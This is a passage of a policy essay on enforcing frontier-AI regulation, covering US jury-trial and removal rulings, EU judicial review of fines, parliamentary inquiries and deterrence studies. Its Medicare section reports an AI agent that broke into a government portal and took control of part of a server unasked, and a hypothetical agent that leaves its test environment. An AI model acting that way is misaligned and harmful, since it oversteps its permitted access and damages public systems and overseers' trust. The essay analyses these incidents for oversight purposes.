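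Congress could copy this system for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an agency could investigate, hold an informal hearing and propose a penalty, if the government had to convince a jury before collecting it. At least eleven other federal statutes already work similarly, according to a brief submitted in the case.

The drawback is that companies now know they can ignore the agency's order and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. The Congressional Research Service thinks more of them may do so, which could give the department more control over enforcement. It also thinks the cost of a trial may still lead some to pay. The department might decline a case because it lacks staff or has other priorities. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* notes that the department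 had not issued a formal policy on when it would sue.

Waiting also costs the company little when no interest builds up. Congress could probably let the court add interest after a verdict, because the company would still owe nothing until a jury found against it.

Congress could also let the developer choose between the agency's tribunal and a jury. A developer that chose the tribunal would voluntarily give up its right to a jury, and some might do so because a tribunal is usually cheaper than a federal trial. Congress could let the agency's own lawyers bring cases, so that the agency would not depend on the Justice Department. The FRONTIER Act avoids the constitutional problem more simply because it sends all penalty claims to court from the start.

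### Who decides what the statute means

A regulator's power also depends on who interprets the law that grants it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly say that these companies had to pay for them. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

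Suppose a law requires developers to report any "loss of control" over a model. An agent built by a developer called Northgate leaves its test environment, and engineers shut it down within a minute. The agency thinks this counts, but Northgate says its engineers never lost control. Before 2024, the agency would probably have won if its reading of the law was reasonable. Now the judge must decide which reading is best, and may reject the agency's even if it is reasonable.

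This makes broad principles riskier for a regulator, because a company can challenge the meaning of almost every important word. It strengthens Schuett and colleagues' case for moving towards specific rules over time. However, a statute can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. If Congress wrote "loss of control, as the agency defines it by rule", a court would check whether the definition stayed within Congress's limits and whether the agency had reasoned properly. *Loper Bright* also left in place deferential review of an agency's factual findings, so a judge would not have to decide afresh what every model test showed.

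An agency would find it harder to stretch an old statute to cover AI. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great national importance. An agency that used a general consumer protection law to stop the release of frontier models would probably face this objection.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that these rulings move power towards courts, juries and the president, whose responsibility the public can see more easily, but make government less able to handle technical problems. This is a fair description of *Loper Bright*. The FCC ruling is milder because the agency's experts can still investigate and build a case, though they then have to persuade a jury with no technical training.

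### Who can dismiss the regulator

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He said only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

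In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. It treated the FTC as an executive body because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues for penalties and other remedies.

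An AI regulator needs at least some of these powers to impose credible sanctions, so Congress can't easily create a federal body that has strong sanctions and a head whom the president can't fire at will. The Supreme Court contrasted such powers with investigating and providing information, which may simply help Congress legislate. An institute that only tested models and reported to Congress might still be allowed a head with protection from dismissal, though the Court did not say exactly where executive power ends.

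The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of a Fed governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that the Court upheld the governors' legal protection because of the Fed's distinct history. A new AI regulator would have no such history, so Congress cannot safely copy the Fed, Majone's familiar example of a body that can make long-term promises believable, for AI.

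The majority argued that with presidential control, voters know whom to blame. This is true in principle, but few people will choose a president because of how one regulator treated one AI company. Three dissenting justices criticised the majority for leaving unclear the fate of many other officials, including those appointed by the head of a department, like the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act.

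Congress can still make political interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to approve important decisions. If the law also reserved seats for both parties, the president's appointees could not punish an unpopular developer on their own. But these rules would also let a minority block a justified fine. State attorneys general may be a better safeguard because *Slaughter* does not let the president dismiss state officials.

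The EU's Court of Justice took almost the opposite view of independence in *Commission v Germany* (2010), case C-518/07. An EU directive required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". In Germany, state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data. Germany argued that these authorities needed independence only from the companies, and that government oversight merely ensured that the authorities followed the law.

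The Court disagreed. It held that the authorities must be free from any direct or indirect outside influence. Even the risk of political influence was unacceptable, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please the government. The Court observed that a state government might partner with a company, want access to its data for tax or police work, or favour local businesses. Governments that depend on AI developers have similar conflicts of interest.

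Germany also argued that democracy required government oversight of the authorities. The Court answered that parliament could still define their powers, help choose their leaders and require reports, and that courts could review their decisions. In Bovens's terms, the Court rejected control in advance but left ample scope for accountability afterwards.

The 2010 ruling does not automatically give national AI authorities the same protection, because Article 70 of the AI Act requires independence but omits the word "complete". A government could argue that the omission allows ordinary ministerial oversight. The ruling also concerned national authorities rather than the Commission. If its standard applied to the AI Office, the office would almost certainly fail it, because the commissioners, who are politicians, take the final decisions.

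### How EU judges review a fine

A company's challenge to an AI Act fine would go first to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The Commission must prove the breach, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The court can annul the finding of a breach but cannot replace it with a different one. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, however, so it can set its own amount. Developers who appeal therefore take a small risk of paying more. Increases are rare, but the General Court slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF in 2007. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

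European judges usually give the Commission some freedom in complex technical assessments, but they still check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. The long dispute over Intel's sales practices shows how demanding that check can be.

In 2009, the European Commission fined Intel about €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position in computer chips. The Commission objected mainly to the rebates Intel gave computer makers for buying all or nearly all their chips from it. It tried to show that even a rival as efficient as Intel could not have matched these offers.

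An invented example shows how the test works. A computer maker needs 100 chips, which normally cost $100 each. It has to buy 80 from Intel because its customers insist on them, so a rival can compete only for the other 20. If the computer maker buys all 100 from Intel, it gets $10 off every chip and pays $9,000 in total. Without the rebate, 80 Intel chips cost $8,000, so the rival would have to supply the other 20 for no more than $1,000, or $50 each. If each chip costs $60 to make, a rival as efficient as Intel would lose money.

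But if the rival could compete for 40 chips, it could charge up to $75 each and still make a profit. The result depends on an estimate of how much business was open to competition. In 2022, the General Court found errors and gaps in the Commission's analysis and held that the Commission had not proved the rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival. A case about an AI model could depend on a similar assumption, such as how much time, computing power and expert help a real attacker would have.

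The General Court left in place the finding that Intel had also paid computer makers to delay or cancel products that used a rival's chips. But it annulled the entire fine because it could not tell how much of the fine related to those payments.

The case had taken 13 years to reach that point. The General Court had upheld the whole decision in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017 because the lower court had not properly considered Intel's criticisms of the test. The Commission lost its final appeal in 2024.

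### Orders that bind during an appeal

A company that wants a Commission decision paused during an appeal must show that it has a serious legal argument and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgement. The judge also weighs the company's interests against the public's. Requests to pause a fine rarely meet this test because the Commission can repay the money with interest if it loses. A company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately.

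Orders to change or withdraw a product can do more lasting damage, but judges do not readily suspend them either. In 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player and to give rivals technical information. Microsoft argued that complying would cause irreparable harm, but the president of the court refused to suspend the order. The court upheld most of the Commission's decision in 2007.

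American judges consider similar questions, including how likely the developer is to win. A developer may find it easier to show irreparable harm in the United States, since it usually cannot recover lost revenue from the government even if it wins. This gives judges a reason to pause a suspension based on weak evidence, so regulators have reason to prepare their evidence before issuing one.

### One breach, three routes

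Suppose Northgate certifies that a model has passed a containment test, then sells it to hospitals. A regulator believes Northgate never ran the test, while Northgate says an earlier test was equivalent. The regulator wants to fine the company 50 million and suspend sales until an outside assessor has tested the model.

| | Agency's own tribunal | Suit before a jury, on the FCC model | Commission decision under appeal |
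|---|---|---|---|
| Who first makes a binding finding of fact | An official of the agency or its commissioners | The jury | The Commission |
| What the government must prove | The breach, to its own tribunal | The whole case, to the jury | The breach, with evidence that satisfies the EU courts |
| How a court reviews the facts | It accepts findings that the record supports | An appeals court seldom overturns the verdict | It checks the evidence and can reset the fine |
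| Must Northgate pay meanwhile? | Yes, unless a court pauses the order | No | Yes, or provide a guarantee |
| Does a suspension bind meanwhile? | Usually, unless a court pauses it | Only if a judge orders it | Yes, unless the court pauses it |
| Time in a real case | *Jarkesy*: 7 years to a final order, 4 more in the courts | AT&T: 4 years from first notice to order, then up to 5 for the government to sue | Intel: 13 years from fine to annulment |

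The agency would have the most control in its own tribunal, but the fine would probably fail in the United States because a false certificate looks like fraud. If the agency charged Northgate only with skipping the test, it would have a better chance under *Atlas Roofing*, but it would have to leave out the company's most serious wrongdoing.

The government would have to prove to the jury that a breach was more likely than not, the standard known as the balance of probabilities. Jurors might struggle to judge whether two containment tests were equivalent, but they would probably have less trouble with an internal message in which a manager admitted the certificate was false. While the case was pending, the government could ask the judge for a temporary injunction against further sales.

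In the EU, the fine and the suspension would both take effect first, and Northgate would then have to persuade the court to intervene, so it would have less to gain from delay.

Assume the government has a 70 percent chance of proving the breach in either a jury trial or an EU appeal. In the United States, the Justice Department has a 60 percent chance of suing, and Northgate would pay seven years after the breach. In the EU, the Commission always acts, and Northgate pays after two years but gets a full refund plus interest if it wins its appeal. At a 10 percent annual return, the expected cost of a 50 million fine in today's terms is 0.6 × 0.7 × 50 million/1.1⁷, or about 11 million, in the United States and 0.7 × 50 million/1.1², or about 29 million, in the EU. The American fine would have to be about 134 million to deter Northgate equally, even though the two courts are equally likely to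 find a breach.

### Delay and legitimacy

AT&T, Intel and Jarkesy fought unusually hard over disputed legal questions, and many companies pay or settle much earlier, so the long delays in these cases do not show that a typical AI sanction would take more than a decade. But frontier developers can also afford to fight, and the first cases under a new AI law will raise many unsettled questions. A small regulator may respond by bringing only easy cases or accepting weak settlements, which would reduce deterrence even if no court ruled against it.

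Judicial review can also make a sanction more defensible. In 2023, the Commission fined Intel again, about €376 million for the payments to delay or cancel rival products. The General Court upheld the finding in December 2025 but reduced the fine to about €237 million. That was less than a quarter of the first fine and came long after the conduct had ended, so it was a much weaker deterrent. But Intel could hardly call it arbitrary after judges had rejected the parts that the Commission could not prove.

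The same would be true of a European fine on an American AI developer. The American government might complain that the EU was attacking a successful foreign company. The Commission could answer more easily if a court had tested the evidence and removed any excess from the fine, though this would not necessarily stop a government determined to retaliate.

Regulators can limit what they lose in a partial defeat by setting a separate fine for each breach. If the regulator had fined Northgate 30 million for skipping the test and 20 million for the false certificate, it could have lost the argument about the certificate and still kept the 30 million.

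## Inquiries by parliaments and auditors into regulators

Breaches that a regulator does not pursue seldom reach a court, but parliaments and auditors can inquire into them. These inquiries have an effect only if a minister, a legislature or the regulator acts on the findings.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz answered a common complaint that the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. Their article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency, such as access to information and the right to complain or sue, and step in when someone reports a problem.

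McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms to police patrols. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on decisions that upset nobody, and because they examine only a sample, they miss many decisions that do upset people. With alarms, the people who were hurt do most of the searching, and legislators get credit for helping them.

Suppose an agency makes 200 decisions a year and gets ten of them badly wrong. A committee that examines five at random has about a 23 percent chance of finding any of the ten. If each bad decision hurts someone who has a 40 percent chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is over 99 percent. But suppose all ten errors are decisions to ignore a developer's skipped safety test. Outsiders may never learn of them, so the chance of a complaint falls almost to zero, while the committee's chance of finding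 one is still about 23 percent.

Secrecy makes routine checks on a regulator more valuable but also harder. A parliamentary committee needs a legal right to see confidential files, people with the security clearance to read them, and staff who can tell whether a test result supports the regulator's decision. Oversight that responds to complaints can still work if the people who see the danger, such as a developer's engineers or an outside tester, have a safe way to report it.

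Technical difficulty makes oversight harder even when nothing is secret. Caputo argues that overseers need to understand why an agency made a decision and know which official was responsible. When they can't follow the substance, they tend to check the procedure instead, such as whether the agency kept a record and gave reasons. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*.

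Checking procedure is better than nothing, but it creates a lot of work. In Caputo's example, an American agency took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. He suggests that legislators and judges could use AI to search such records for the assumptions that matter. This could greatly help a small committee, but one investigating an AI developer would need to avoid relying on that developer's model.

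### Four inquiries into other regulators

In a 2020 report on merger control and antitrust proceedings, the European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission's competition department relied heavily on others to report violations. The Commission had limited capacity to monitor markets and opened few cases on its own initiative. It learned of most cartels from members who confessed in return for lower fines. The auditors concluded that the Commission had generally used its powers well in the cases it decided. They also noted that its competition fines were among the largest in the world, but that it had never properly assessed whether they deterred violations.

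The auditors recommended more active detection and better measurement of results. Two years later, the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, which lets the Commission act against the largest online platforms without first proving harm in each market. The audit may have strengthened the case for the law, but the Commission was already preparing the law when the auditors reported.

A regulator can also detect misconduct and do too little about it. An Australian royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents, investigated misconduct by banks and other financial firms. Kenneth Hayne, the former High Court judge who led it, observed in his 2018 interim report that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices financial firms' conduct, rarely went to court and often negotiated an outcome with the firm instead. Over ten years, ASIC's infringement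 notices to the major banks had totalled less than A$1.3 million, while the largest of those banks earned more than A$9 billion in a single year.

In his 2019 final report, Hayne told ASIC to begin each case by asking whether a court should decide the consequences. ASIC adopted the slogan "Why not litigate?" and set up a separate enforcement office. It soon lost a prominent case against Westpac over the bank's lending checks, and by 2021 it had dropped the slogan. The inquiry clearly changed how ASIC behaved, but the change depended partly on political support, which weakened when the government turned to economic recovery after the pandemic.

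On Hayne's recommendation, Parliament also created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority in 2021 to regularly review ASIC and the regulator of banks' financial soundness. In its first review of ASIC, in 2022, the authority judged the regulator generally effective in the areas it examined but found weaknesses in how ASIC used data and technology. In 2023, the government decided to lengthen the interval between reviews from two years to five. With five years between reviews, most of the officials whose decisions are criticised could have left by the time a review is published.

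The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated some of its checks on Boeing to the company itself. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The committee investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others.

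The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do some safety checks on its behalf. Investigators found that several of them knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of the software. Boeing itself had judged that a reaction this slow could be catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that these employees had told the FAA. It also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

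The committee published its report in September 2020, and Congress passed a reform law that December. The law requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and provides for fines when managers interfere with their work. Boeing's problems continued, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. However, this was a manufacturing failure, and the law mainly concerned the approval of designs.

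The records mattered more than the hearings in this case because no outside observer could have learned about the simulator test by watching the FAA. A future inquiry into licensed AI verifiers would need similar access to records showing what the verifiers told the developer and what they left out of their reports to the government.

In Britain, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee examined who routinely scrutinises regulators. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) described regulators with too many objectives and little help from ministers in choosing between them. It also found that parliamentary scrutiny was patchy because committees lacked time and staff. The committee proposed an independent Office for Regulatory Performance to review regulators regularly and help Parliament hold them to account. The government of the time did not create one, and it was under less pressure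 to act because the inquiry, unlike the Boeing one, had not followed a disaster.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia's first major inquiry into a frontier developer arose from a research task about medical spending. In June 2026, OpenAI gave the task to an internal agent that lacked its public models' usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

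The agent took control of part of a government server without anyone asking it to. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

The breach happened early on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox only once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

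Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. Prime Minister Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, 93 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 55 days to notice the breach and waited another 29 before sending the email. Albanese's office heard nine days after that.

A deadline for reporting incidents addresses only part of this delay. A rule like the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 55 days before OpenAI knew of the breach. Finding the breach sooner would have required a duty to monitor agents while they run. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

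OpenAI's disclosure policy did not help either. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that OpenAI published six other incident reports on 16 September under a new framework, which put cases affecting third parties on a slower track. An official at Services Australia then planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual agreement. Waiting until the portal was safe made sense for security reasons, but the agreement would also have let the agency influence when the public learned of its own slow response.

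McCubbins and Schwartz use the term "fire alarm" for oversight that relies on others to report problems. In this case, the alarm was raised only because OpenAI, the company responsible, chose to report the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A law that severely punished every reported incident would make companies less willing to report them.

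### What the hearing and the review produced

Albanese revealed the breach in late September while at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 6 October, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon flew in from the United States and apologised.

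Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to establish the facts before contacting anyone, but conceded that it should have shared partial information sooner. He told the committee that the company now monitored models in real time during training tests. This had allowed it to report a breach of a New South Wales government system within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also supported compulsory incident reporting.

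An earlier Australian inquiry, by a Senate committee examining AI in 2024, had got much less from the industry. Its report complained of companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). By October 2026, OpenAI had admitted a breach, the government was preparing new laws, and the company was involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. These circumstances gave OpenAI strong reasons to cooperate, which the 2024 committee could not have created by asking better questions.

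The 2026 hearings also exposed a gap in law enforcement. Asked by independent MP Kate Chaney, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law. Offences such as hacking usually require proof that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult to show when an AI agent chose the method itself.

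Meanwhile, the government had ordered a "rapid review". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it, together with the Office of AI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These bodies understood the systems and could handle secret material, which made a quick review possible. But Services Australia had missed the email and several of the others had helped manage the response, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

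On 10 November, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the findings secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Defence Minister Richard Marles still cited the unpublished report as evidence that Australia's cyber defences were very good. Without the findings, Parliament could not check whether the reviewers had reached that conclusion or how they had qualified it.

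Many details of the government's delay came out separately, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence. On 23 November, the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. One message shows that the prospect of questions had already influenced officials. On 19 September, a member of the minister's staff suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

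The published recommendations commit the government to less than the word "accepted" suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, under which the government would "consider" compulsory reporting with time limits. The government could do so and still decide against it. The fourth concerns legal protection for companies that report incidents. Under another, officials would examine options for criminal law reform. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no starting date.

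### The planned regulator

On the day it released the recommendations, the government went further and announced that it would create an AI safety regulator able to impose "significant penalties". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that officials were already writing the legislation. The AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise and assess models, while the regulator would enforce the rules, much as the British Commons committee proposed for AISI.

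The government's plan would require companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) found that each of these six duties matches a recommendation in a letter the joint committee sent to Albanese on 12 October. The committee probably helped shape the plan, though the government had promised national AI standards in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach.

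| Subject | Government's announced position | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia | Whether computing power, capability, revenue or another measure sets the threshold |
| Penalties | "Significant penalties" for breaking the rules | The amounts, and whether directors or senior officers can be liable |
| Incident reports | Compulsory and rapid | What counts as an incident, and the deadline |
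| Model evaluation | Companies must allow it | How much access evaluators get, and how they protect trade secrets |
| Criminal law | Officials will consider options | Whether to create any new offence |
| The regulator itself | A new body, working with the AI Safety Institute | Its independence, its funding and who holds it to account |

Even the entries in the middle column are only policy until Parliament passes a law. The government had earlier hoped to introduce a bill by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. By November, it was promising further details by the end of the year and a bill in 2027.

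The most unusual proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the conduct. They would still need a way to define harm, since an agent that copies a list of file names does much less damage than one that shuts down a hospital.

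The burden of proof also matters. Under Australia's similar offence for foreign bribery, the company must prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent the crime. If an AI offence instead made prosecutors prove that the precautions were unreasonable, they would need detailed evidence from inside the developer. The recommendation to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" would be easier to apply, because a clear duty, such as reporting within three days, would already define the breach.

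In its final report, the joint committee proposed barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report about incidents. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

An invented example shows what this protection would gain and lose. A developer discovers a breach that carries a fine of A$100 million and thinks the government has a 10 percent chance of finding it unaided. If reporting leads to a certain fine, silence is cheaper on average unless the extra penalty for concealment exceeds A$900 million. If the protection gives the regulator only a 30 percent chance of proving a reported breach from its own evidence, the expected fine for reporting falls to A$30 million, and an extra penalty of just over A$200 million makes silence more expensive.

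Protecting companies that report a breach weakens deterrence of the breach itself, because the expected fine after a report falls from A$100 million to A$30 million. Parliament could limit this effect by protecting only companies that report on time and fix the problem. It would also need to decide whether a regulator may use a report to find other evidence. If a court excluded all the evidence that a report had helped investigators find, reporting early could give a company almost an amnesty.

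The regulator's independence may prove as important as its powers. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government wants to attract data centres and reap AI's benefits while responding to public distrust. Ministers also hope that persuading companies to train models in Australia will give the authorities more influence over them. Wanting to attract both data centres and model training gives ministers a reason to be lenient. ASIC's record shows that even a regulator with court powers can get used to negotiating, so the bill should protect the new regulator's leadership and budget and require it to publish its reasons for closing serious cases.

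### From recommendations to change

In November 2024, the Australian Senate's AI committee issued its final report, which called for a dedicated AI law. Ministers tabled their response on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later (Australian Government, 2026). The Senate expects a response within three months but has no easy way to punish a late one. OpenAI released several generations of models in the meantime, so some of the committee's technical evidence was out of date before the government responded.

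British governments undertake to answer select committee reports within two months, but a quick reply does not guarantee action. The Lords committee, for example, did not get the new office it proposed. A duty to reply is more useful if ministers must say what they will do and by when, and if the same committee can call them back after the deadline. Select committees set up for a single inquiry usually dissolve after reporting, so ministers have a reason to wait.

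This is a good argument for the standing parliamentary committee on AI that the joint committee recommended in late 2026 as one of its 46 proposals. The Australian Parliament's public accounts committee had already made a similar proposal, for a joint statutory committee to provide continuous oversight. That proposal mainly concerned the government's own use of AI, so the new committee's remit would also have to cover the regulator and the developers.

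Auditors often have a better system for following up. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), which covers the FDA, publishes a *Recommendations Tracker*. In September 2026, it listed 1,051 recommendations that the department or its partners had not carried out and 3,529 that they had completed since the 2017 financial year. These figures are not a success rate, because some open recommendations are recent and some completed ones are trivial. But the public list makes it harder for an agency to agree to a change and then forget it, and the inspector general marks the unfinished changes that would do the most good.

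An AI regulator's auditor could keep a similar public list. The auditor would not need deep knowledge of machine learning to check whether the regulator had followed up complaints and collected its fines. The Government Accountability Office's planned reports on verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would cover only a small part of this work.

The Australian National Audit Office has already done a similar audit of AI in Medicare, examining how the health department managed a model that helps detect fraud. It found that the department had identified 3,779 cases of fraud or non-compliance in 2024–25, while the model had contributed to finding eight potential cases, worth an estimated A$5.2 million. The department had not assessed whether AI could strengthen its work, although its checks were limited compared with the estimated cost of non-compliance. The department agreed to all three recommendations,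 but the auditors would need to follow up to find out whether anything changed.

Some audit offices can examine the technology in more depth. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Its auditors checked areas such as data quality, privacy, security and who was responsible for each system. The work was demanding, but the algorithms performed defined tasks, and the government bodies using them had to give the auditors access to their files.

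Judging whether an AI regulator was right to clear a frontier model would be much harder. The auditor would need the test results, staff who could spot a badly designed test, and perhaps access to the model. Few people with that skill work in audit offices. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, made a similar complaint about the November plan, asking where the government would find people capable of testing models and investigating incidents. The question is fair, although the society's members would benefit from the hiring.

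An audit office could borrow specialists from a public evaluation institute, unless it was auditing that institute's work. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute will probably have supplied the evidence behind the regulator's most important decisions, so the auditors would need experts from elsewhere. A foreign institute such as Britain's AISI could lend them if both governments agreed in advance on security clearances and access to developers' secrets.

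## Experiments and statistical studies of penalties

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of how penalties affect frontier-AI developers. There are only a handful of companies to compare, and the European Commission could not fine them before August 2026. The best evidence comes from older industries, where regulators have punished many companies for similar breaches, and from an experiment with parents at nurseries.

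### What one fine taught other mills

When a regulator fines one company, others may conclude that the regulator is willing to fine them too. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured this effect among 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. Each mill's permit limited how much of two common pollutants it could release into the water, and the mill had to report its releases every month. The data for 1988 to 1996 contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

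Shimshack and Ward compared the mills' compliance in the year after their regulator fined any mill in the state with their compliance at other times, controlling for factors including each mill's size, past emissions and inspections. They estimate that one fine reduced violations across the state by about 64 percent in the first year and 27 percent in the second. Mills that only heard about the fine improved almost as much as the mill that paid it.

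Whether a regulator imposed a fine mattered much more than the size of the fine. A fine that was 1 percent larger reduced violations by about 0.11 percent, so doubling it would reduce them by about 7 percent if the relationship held at that scale. An extra inspection also reduced violations, but by far less than an extra fine. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, but there were only 44 of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. These results fit the view of the judges Becker mentioned, that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Unlike Becker's estimates, they concern companies.

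The main weakness is that regulators did not time fines at random. A state that had become stricter might have fined one mill while putting pressure on the others in different ways. All 24 fines came from just 8 of the 23 authorities, so a few unusual cases could have shaped the result. The mills also measured their own emissions. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, and employees who lied risked prison. But a mill that feared a fine had more reason to lie, and such lies would make fines look more effective than they were.

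### A fine that increased lateness

People can also learn from a fine that breaking a rule is cheap. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, they only counted the late parents. Six of the nurseries then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled, and they did not fall back to their earlier level when the nurseries dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

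One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them pay for the extra time instead. Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that a penalty changes what people know. Before the fine, parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and the nursery might have asked them to take their child elsewhere. Once the fine was set at 10 shekels, they could infer that the consequences were mild.

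*Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes a replication that turned the nursery experiment into written scenarios for people recruited online, and Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup reported a laboratory test in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. These methods can test the explanation on more people and under tighter control, but neither they nor the original experiment can show how a company with a legal department would behave. The original experiment covered ten nurseries in one city and tested only a small fine, so it doesn't show that a large one would have failed.

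The mills may have learned that their regulator was tougher than they had thought, and the parents that their nursery was more lenient, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. The first fine under any new AI law will likewise show developers how strict their regulator is. If they expect the Commission to impose something near its ceiling of 3 percent of turnover, and its first fine for a serious breach is a tenth of that, they will probably take the law less seriously than before.

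Very small penalties are even more dangerous. A large developer could treat the FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day for failing to register as the price of staying off the register. A small fine could also undermine voluntary testing. A developer may let Britain's AISI examine its models partly because its staff think a responsible company should. If Parliament set a small fine for refusing, managers could argue that the company was free to refuse as long as it paid, and repealing the fine might not bring the old attitude back. Companies probably feel less guilt than parents do, so the effect may be weaker, but a legislature has little reason to take the risk when it could set a higher fine.

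### What publicity adds to a fine

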